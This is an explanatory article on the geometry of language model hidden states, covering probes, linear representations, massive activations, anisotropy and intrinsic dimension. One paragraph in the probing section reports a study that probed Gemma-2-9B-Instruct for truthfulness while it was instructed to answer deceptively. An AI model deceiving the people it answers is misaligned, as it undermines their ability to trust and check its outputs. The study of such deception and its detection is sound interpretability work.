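# The geometry of language model representations and what it shows about stored knowledge

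## How a language model turns text into points in a space

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. The network turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers, changes that list step by step, and converts the final version into a prediction. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, and three mark a point in a room. Each list in the model LLaMa-7B has 4,096 numbers, so it marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but we can calculate distances and angles in it the same way as in a room.

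Researchers study where these points lie because the positions carry information about the text and about what the model learned in training. It is hard to say what kind of information, because the network's later steps may not use a pattern that researchers find in the numbers, and a model may store a fact that never appears in its answers.

### From tokens to a prediction

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a program splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 family of models, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Each of the five words here is common enough to be a single token. The model then looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. At this stage, "France" has the same vector in every sentence.

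Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* describes the transformer in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. LLaMa-7B has 32 layers, and each makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions: at "is", it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it draws from them. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. With h for the running vector, one layer does this:

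h ← h + attention(norm(h) at this and earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

Here "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The model has to encode word order separately. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position at the start, while LLaMA rotates vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position.

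After the last layer, the model uses a second table, the unembedding, which also has one vector per token. It scores each token by multiplying the final vector at "is" with that token's vector, number by number, and summing the products. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. A well-trained model gives "Paris" the highest probability.

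A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Our five-token sentence produces 160 of them in a 32-layer model, and each is a point in what is called the latent space. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of the current token, and by the last layer the next-token prediction can be read directly from it. The point for "is" therefore starts out representing little more than the word itself and ends up at a position that makes "Paris" a likely next token. The word "is" contains no information about France, so attention must have brought that information from another token position.

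The weights are the numbers in the two tables and in the attention and MLP parts. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed afterward. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text.

### Distance, direction and shape

Researchers commonly compare hidden states in two ways. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity compares only the points' directions from the origin. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The points (3,0) and (6,0) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 3 apart.

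The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can change a result. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMa, the vector at the first position of a text grows far longer than the others in the middle layers. This outlier can dominate any plot based on Euclidean distance, but its length doesn't affect cosine similarity, which ignores length. However, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a handful of "rogue" dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity of any two tokens.

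A more basic problem, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, is that training doesn't determine how distances and angles should be measured. It optimizes a model's predictions, which depend only on the dot products of final hidden states with unembedding vectors. For example, if the final hidden state is (2,3) and two words have the vectors (1,0) and (1,1), their scores are 2 and 5, and the cosine between the two words is about 0.71. If we multiply the second coordinate of every word vector by ten and divide that of the hidden state by ten, the scores and the model's predictions stay the same, but the cosine drops to about 0.10. The training objective doesn't favor either version, so any distance in latent space depends on the measure we choose.

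This research often uses four geometric terms. A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest. A direction is a line through latent space along which researchers take some property, such as formality, to increase. A subspace is the flat region that one or more directions span, like a line or plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface on which a set of points lies. It may bend through many dimensions even if one number is enough to locate a point on it.

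Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, so researchers can plot data with thousands of dimensions on two axes. It assumes that the directions with the most variation are the most interesting, which is not always true. A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state in the middle of a run, for instance by adding a vector to it, to see how the output changes.

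A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list. This can be written as h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the learned directions and nearly all of the f's are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a list of 16,384 directions for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The rebuilt hidden states were close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89, but still missed a noticeable part of them. Even a direction with a recognisable meaning may not control the model's behaviour.

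### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meaning lies along directions is older than the transformer. In 2013, researchers at Google trained static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) repeats an earlier finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". The researchers also built a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions of this form, many of them about countries and capitals. They answered each question by computing the target point and choosing the word with the highest cosine similarity to it, excluding the words in the question. In a comparison of methods on the same data, their skip-gram model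 got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones exactly right.

These scores are high for plain addition and subtraction, although discarding the question words removes some likely wrong answers. Such high scores did not carry over to every test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a rival set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on analogies but below 30% on a larger benchmark. Transformers sometimes use similar arithmetic. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that when models complete patterns such as Poland to Warsaw, China to Beijing, a key step is often just the MLP layers adding a vector.

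The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in latent space. Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of the hypothesis. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") all point in the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can detect the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing unrelated concepts. Park and colleagues also show mathematically that a suitable measure of angle unifies the three senses. Under this measure, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles.

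They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, including country to capital, the word pairs lined up much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" changed the top prediction from "king" to "queen". Lee and colleagues report that later work found even random vectors to be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, so the right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. The theory covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding, so its guarantees don't extend to earlier layers.

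The hypothesis has strong and weak versions. A strong version holds that all the features a model uses are directions. There are counterexamples, such as the months of the year, which lie on a circle (see, for example, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*). A weak version holds that some features are directions. This is well supported, but so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right.

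### Knowledge from the weights and knowledge from the prompt

A hidden state may point towards "Paris" because the weights link France to Paris or because the prompt mentioned the link a line earlier. Researchers tell these two sources apart by making them conflict. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. An answer of "Warsaw" then has to come from the weights, and "London" from the prompt.

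Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models with 47,299 prompts about capitals. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, though model families differed considerably. In Qwen3-14B, one change to the question template shifted the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points, so a model does not have a fixed tendency to answer from memory rather than from the prompt. They also checked whether each model could answer without the false statement. Some of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test. Because these models had no memorised answer to give, their following the prompt is not evidence of a preference for the prompt over memory.

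### Stored, decodable, used, expressed

"The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" can mean at least four things.

A fact is stored if the weights hold it, so that some prompt that does not contain the answer can elicit it. It is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden states at some layer while the model processes a given text. A fact can be stored without being decodable. For example, while a model processes a bread recipe, its weights still link France to Paris, but there is no reason to expect any hidden state to encode that link.

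A model uses a fact in its hidden states if changing the fact there changes what the model writes. When a model reads "She lived in the capital of France for ten", a probe might well find Paris in the hidden states, but the next word is "years" whichever city it is. *Verbalizable Representations* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was readable from the hidden states whatever the task. Swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish.

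A model expresses a fact if it states the fact in its output. It can also use a fact without expressing it. To complete "The river that runs through the capital of France is the" with "Seine", for example, it may represent Paris internally without writing the word. In the same set of experiments, a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but replacing the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, across sixteen kinds of question, gave the matching new answer in 76 of 192 trials.

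A model can satisfy one of the four senses without satisfying those before it, because the prompt can supply information missing from the weights. For example, a model that has never stored the capital of France can still express it if the previous sentence states it.

A language model may fail to answer questions about facts in its training text if those facts always appear in the same wording. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models trained on invented biographies and on questions about some of the people in them. When the training text gave each biography in a single wording, the models correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the remaining people. When it gave each biography in five wordings, with the sentences shuffled, they correctly answered over 96.6%, although the facts were in the training text both times.

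Something similar holds for much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it given the original text leading up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since encoding requires one success and knowledge requires four. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a gap by comparing what a probe of the model's internal states ranks as correct with what the model's output probabilities favour.

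### What a probe's success shows

Suppose researchers collect hidden states at the words "France", "Japan", "Peru" and so on, label each with the right capital, and train a probe that then names the capitals almost without error. The hidden states may contain the capitals, but the probe would be just as accurate if they contained only the country's identity, which every model has from its embedding table, and the probe had learned the capitals from its labels.

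Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and used that tag every time the word appeared. No model can have learned these random tags from language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

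| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could do nearly as well on nonsense labels, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

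*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word one fixed random tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for such a task is pure memorising. A control also detects only the shortcut it was designed for. When the likely shortcut is position in the text, for example, the random labels have to be assigned by position, as they are in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). For the capitals, one could give each country a random city as its control label, or test the probe only on countries missing from its training set.

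A failed probe is no more conclusive than a successful one, because the information may be present under different labels. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to identify black and white discs from its hidden states were only 62–75% accurate. When researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%, so the information had been there in linear form.

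A probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. An experimenter has to intervene to test that, for example by deleting the direction the probe relies on and measuring how the model's performance changes. Results vary between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear maps recovered a word's category in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found often had little effect on the model's predictions.

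Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that separates true from false statements, applying it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the 200 directions that best matched the probe and the 200 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Only 22 directions were on both lists. Removing these shared directions flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that were only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random directions flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only directions was smaller on statements that had not been used to rank them (12.2% against 8.5%), so the probe-only directions may affect the model's answers more than the first figures suggest. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", regardless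 of the facts, so removing the shared directions did not make the model honest.

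## How tokens group and move from layer to layer

The hidden states at one token position form a path. In LLaMa-7B, the path starts at the token's embedding and gains a point after each of the 32 layers. Two recent studies followed such paths. The first drew them, and the second measured whether tokens that lie close together lead to similar predictions.

### Following GPT-2 and LLaMa layer by layer

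For *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens and LLaMa-7B on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, all from books written before 1919. (They say they used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large but report 12 layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2.) In each layer they recorded six vectors per token: the rescaled inputs to attention and to the MLP, the outputs of both, and the residual stream after each addition. They then reduced the vectors to a few dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) and with UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and places neighbours close together in a flat layout where possible.

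Before drawing the paths, they scaled every vector to length 1. Hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, with a jump in the last one, and without this scaling the late layers would dominate the plot. The growth also means that an added vector of a given length turns a later hidden state less. Adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle turns a hidden state of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 6.

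In both models, the points for successive layers move steadily across the PCA plot. Ning and colleagues averaged over passages or over positions before plotting, so the plot shows a drift common to many tokens. The path of a single token, such as "France" in one sentence, could look different.

Part of the pattern reflects only a token's position in the text. The vectors that GPT-2 adds for each position form a helix, as earlier work had found, and the helix is still visible in the middle layers in plots of all 15 pairs of the first six principal components. In LLaMa, the earliest positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. This could come from the way LLaMa encodes position, or from attention outputs becoming more alike as they mix more earlier tokens, but the plots don't show which. Anyone who finds a smooth curve in hidden states should check whether it reflects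 only token position.

The study's main new finding is that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy separate regions of the plot in the middle layers, defined somewhat arbitrarily as layers 2–8 of GPT-2 and 6–27 of LLaMa, counting from 0. These outputs are the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream, not the hidden states themselves. The separation suggests that attention and MLPs add vectors in different directions over many layers, but it does not show what information those vectors carry.

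### What a two-dimensional plot can invent or hide

A PCA plot can hide a gap between two groups of points, but it can't create one. PCA rotates the cloud of points and then drops all but two coordinates, which can shorten distances but never lengthen them. For example, dropping the third coordinate puts (0,0,0) and (0,0,5) on the same spot.

Averaging can create a gap between overlapping groups, however. The heights of individual men and women overlap widely, but the average heights of large random groups of men and women hardly overlap. Ning and colleagues averaged over passages before making their PCA plots, so the gap between attention and MLP outputs might be narrower for individual tokens. Their UMAP plots used individual vectors, fitting the layout on 100,000 of them and then placing 500,000 others. The gap also appeared in every repeated run of UMAP.

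UMAP has problems of its own, which researchers understand best in a related method, t-SNE. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE plot doesn't change if we add the same amount to every squared distance between points. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both gives 101 and 104, which correspond to distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters are now barely separated, but the t-SNE plot is the same.

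Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster, and adding a single point to a dataset could make two real clusters disappear from the plot. The proofs don't cover UMAP, but *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters in both t-SNE and UMAP plots may not match the original space.

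In some UMAP runs on LLaMa, for example, a few stray points squeezed all the others into a small area. One was the output of the MLP in layer 20 at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes". Others came from attention in layer 19 at vertical bars in a different book. The full stop and the bars practically overlapped in the plot, but the full stop's vector and one of the bars' vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

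The gap between attention and MLP outputs is probably real, since two methods with different weaknesses both show it. Training a linear classifier on the full vectors to distinguish the two kinds of output would be a more direct test.

### The outsized first token

Ning and colleagues left the first token out of many of their plots because its hidden state is so long in the middle layers. The special marker that LLaMa normally puts at the start of every text doesn't cause this length. When they fed each token in the vocabulary to the model on its own, the vast majority developed very long hidden states. This is surprising because LLaMa encodes only the relative positions of tokens, so it has no obvious way to detect which one is first.

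A few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states become several orders of magnitude larger than normal, and researchers call these values massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how they arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention amounts to multiplying its vector by the same matrix in every text. This turns the vector towards a particular direction, and an early MLP produces a very large output for any vector that points that way. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 of 32 adds the massive activations, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Of the model's 32,000 tokens, 31,887 trigger this process when they come first. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger it, because several attention heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

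In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the values to layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, a model with no start marker. From that layer on, the first token's hidden state kept nearly the same direction across layers and inputs. The exact trigger is still under study. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether the values appear, and that a condition earlier work relied on holds in only a few models.

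The longest vector in a text therefore contains very little information about that text. As *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the hidden states of a fixed first token can't depend on the text that follows, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector still seems to have a function, because many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which lets them add almost nothing to the residual stream when they have no useful information to move.

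Models can focus attention on the first token without outsized values, though. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with an extra rescaling step after each attention and MLP output. The extra step cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520. The share of heads focusing on the first token barely changed (44.7% against 46.0%), and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.1 to 9.8.

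### Hidden states that share a direction

Ordinary tokens can also distort measurements if their hidden states have a large component in common. For example, the hidden states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) each have a length of √101, and their shared first coordinate gives them a dot product of 100, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0.5, 0.5), removes the shared component and leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), whose cosine similarity is −1.

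The value of −1 is misleading too, because any two different points lie on exactly opposite sides of their mean. If the sample also includes (10,−1,0) and (10,0,−1), the mean becomes (10,0,0), and subtracting it gives the first two vectors a cosine similarity of 0. The result depends on which other tokens are in the sample, so researchers who subtract the mean should report how they calculated it.

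Hidden states are anisotropic if they point in some directions more than others. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors for all words therefore seemed to occupy a narrow cone.

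Later work found that much of the cone is an offset like the 10 in our example. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes a 2021 finding that the hidden states drift together in one direction, and that subtracting their average leaves them spread almost evenly. *All Bark and No Bite* traced the effect to a few "rogue" dimensions rather than the whole space.

Researchers have also become less inclined to treat anisotropy as a defect. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review evidence that some of the usual measures are unreliable, and that a perfectly even spread can conflict with clustering similar words. They also found that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less during the later part of training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. The effect was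 weaker or absent on average in EuroBERT, a multilingual model with a different training task. How common a word is can therefore affect its geometry, separately from its meaning.

Anisotropy is a much bigger problem in some models than in others. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embeddings of six modern models and found that those of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic model.

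"Anisotropy" can also refer to a different quantity, the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one outsized token is enough to make this share large. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then:

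share along the leading direction ≥ M / (M + R)

Suppose a text has 1,001 tokens, where the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1. M is 1,000,000 and R is 1,000, so the share is at least 0.999, even if the other 1,000 vectors are spread across all directions. The first token would barely affect the average cosine similarity, because it belongs to only 2 in every 1,001 pairs. A report that hidden states are highly anisotropic may therefore mean that ordinary tokens' vectors lie in a cone or that a single token's vector is extremely long.

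Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the effect in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. That token's hidden state then stayed no more than twice as long as the others. Their measure of how evenly the hidden states spread over directions normally drops to 0.02 bits, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits. Tokens with unusually long hidden states can therefore distort estimates of how many dimensions the hidden states fill.

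### The same token in different contexts

Ethayarajh measured how much context changes a word's hidden states by calculating their average cosine similarity across different sentences, then subtracting the average similarity between random words in the same layer. The subtraction can reverse the conclusion. If two occurrences of "dog" have a similarity of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than random words typically are, even though 0.95 seems high on its own.

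After this correction, the vectors for different occurrences of the same word grew less alike in deeper layers of GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. In GPT-2's last layer, they were hardly more alike than the vectors for random words. Words like "the", "of" and "to" varied the most, although they have few distinct meanings. This variation seems to depend on the variety of contexts a word appears in rather than its number of dictionary senses. On average, a single fixed vector per word could account for less than 5% of the variation among that word's vectors.

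Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested whether this scatter has anything to do with what the model predicts next. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages that were either 15 tokens or 500–600 tokens long. Every passage ended in a full stop, which gave them the same token in 1,000 different contexts, or 499,500 pairs. At each layer, they measured the straight-line distance and the angle between the two hidden states in each pair. They then compared these with how much the model's final predictions differed, using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

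D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q) + Σ q log(q/p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after the first and second passages. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after one passage and 0.8 and 0.2 after the other, the divergence is about 0.08. If the second pair is 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the divergence is about 3.5. For each layer, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between distance and divergence, which is 1 if pairs that lie further apart always have more different predictions, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

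For the full stops, the correlation rose gradually with depth, whether they used distance or angle. They repeated the test on the fourth token from the end, which differs from passage to passage. There, the angle had no relation to the predictions in the early layers but a clear positive one in the later layers. Straight-line distance had no stable relation at any depth. Because distance depends on both angle and length, the difference must come from length:

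‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

When they shuffled the words of the passages, the link between angle and prediction was no longer consistent.

This result follows partly from the models' design, which rescales the last hidden state before the unembedding. Two final hidden states that point in the same direction, like (3,0) and (6,0), therefore give the same prediction, however far apart they are. The more informative finding is how long before the last layer the angle starts to matter.

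### From building context to predicting

Haim and McNamee also intervened to test whether the model uses the angle, which a correlation can't show. They gave the models 144 prompts, one for each combination of month and interval, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is". Llama chose the right month for 95% of them, Mistral for 85% and Qwen for 70%.

The first intervention changed the input. To turn March into June at a given layer, they averaged the hidden states at "June" over all prompts containing it, subtracted the average for "March", and added the difference at the token "March". If the layers above still use that token, the model should shift from May towards August. The second intervention changed the answer. They averaged the hidden states at the prompt's last token separately for each month the model predicted, then added the August average minus the May average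 at that token. They measured success as the change in August's score relative to May's.

In all three models, changing the input had a larger effect than changing the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect in the last third. The switch would fall around layer 21 of 32 in Llama and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen. The switching points for tasks about days of the week and clock times differed by at most 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer.

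Haim and McNamee interpret this as a shift from processing context to forming a prediction. A fairly simple account fits the interventions. By the last third, attention has probably already moved the information about March to the end of the prompt, so changing it at its original position comes too late. A probe might still detect "March" there, but the model would no longer be using it from that position. In the earliest layers, the last token is the same word in every prompt and has taken in little context, so the averages for May and August barely differ and the second intervention adds almost nothing.

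Two more interventions separated direction from length. Changing only the length of a hidden state had no effect at any layer, as expected in models that rescale vectors before using them. Changing only the direction worked at the last token in the last third of the layers, but failed at the input tokens in every layer. That failure is harder to explain, because early layers also rescale their inputs, so direction should matter in those layers too, and adding the full difference vector had worked there. The evidence is therefore good that direction controls the prediction at the last token in late layers, but there is less support for the claim that it has no such role earlier.

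Other measurements give different boundaries. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the layers according to when the first token's outsized values appear and fade, which puts the boundaries at about 20% and 85% of depth. They also tested several models on multiple-choice science questions and found that linear probes did best on hidden states between 25% and 75% of depth. When they instead applied the unembedding directly to each layer's hidden states, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. Information that helps answer a question can therefore be decoded well before the model puts it into a form that produces the answer.

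## How many dimensions the hidden states fill at each layer

A hidden state in a 7-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 coordinates, but the hidden states for many texts may not vary independently along all of them. The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe it locally. For example, a point on a winding mountain road has a latitude, a longitude and an altitude, but the road's intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance from its start is enough to locate the point.

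Principal component analysis would give three dimensions for the road, because it fits only flat subspaces. To allow for curves, researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

### Estimating dimension from two distances

TwoNN, a widely used estimator, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and second-nearest neighbour (r₂). It works because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Halving the radius of a disc leaves a quarter of its area, but halving the radius of a ten-dimensional ball leaves only 1/1,024 of its volume. So if the density of points is even around a given point, the chance that r₁ is less than half of r₂ is 1/4 in two dimensions and about 1/1,000 in ten. In many dimensions, the two distances are usually almost equal.

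Let μ be the ratio r₂/r₁ and d the dimension. The probability that the ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ, which gives the density that Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, used:

p(μ) = d · μ^(−d−1)

For N points with independent ratios, the log-likelihood of d is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ. It is highest where its derivative, N/d − Σ ln μ, equals zero, so the best estimate is:

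d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.08, 1.20 and 1.07. Their logarithms are about 0.049, 0.095, 0.077, 0.182 and 0.068, which add up to 0.471. The estimated dimension is 5/0.471, or about 10.6. The statistical error is roughly 45% with five points and about 1% with 10,000.

### Why the estimate depends on scale

The estimated dimension of hidden states can depend on the scale at which we measure it, as it does for a sheet of paper. The sheet is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at the scale of a centimetre. If we crumple it into a ball, it looks three-dimensional again from a distance. Noise in hidden states acts like the paper's thickness and usually raises the estimate at small scales. Curvature and uneven density can distort the estimate at large scales.

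Valeriani and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the calculation on random halves, quarters and smaller fractions of the data, which moves the nearest neighbours further apart but throws points away. The GRIDE estimator (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) keeps all the points and compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours instead. If μ now stands for that ratio, its density is:

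p(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

B(k,k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With k = 1, the formula reduces to the TwoNN density. For larger k, researchers search numerically for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. They repeat this for several values of k and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes.

### A high-dimensional phase in the middle layers

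*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied GRIDE to five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers took 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, which mixes web text, code, books and research papers. They recorded the hidden state at the last token because only that one can contain information about the whole sequence. They used a k of around 32 in most cases, and doubling or halving it had little effect.

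The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 in all five models. In four of them, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the final layers was usually smaller, but in OLMo it was as high as the first. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models retested.

Two controls suggest that the peak comes from what the models learned. First, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each collection, which preserves how often each word occurs but destroys grammar and meaning. The dimension stayed low in every layer. Shuffled text is harder to predict than normal text, so unpredictability alone doesn't produce a high dimension. Second, they measured Pythia at several points during training and found that the dimension grew in all layers and the peak became sharper.

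In models that predicted text better, the number of dimensions tended to peak at an earlier layer (the correlation between prediction error and the depth at which the peak began was 0.65). Their peaks were also slightly higher, but this could be chance (the correlation between error and height was −0.46). These figures come from 15 combinations of model and text collection, but only five models, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

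More recent studies have found the middle-layer peak in other models. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found it in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B and OLMo-2-13B. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) used a different estimator and found that dimension rises until mid-depth, then falls or plateaus, in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

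### Comparing neighbours across layers

Two layers can have the same dimension and still arrange texts differently. Cheng and colleagues compared arrangements with a measure called information imbalance. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A, then ranked all the other texts by their distance from it in layer B and noted where that neighbour came. For N texts:

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) × the sum of these ranks in B

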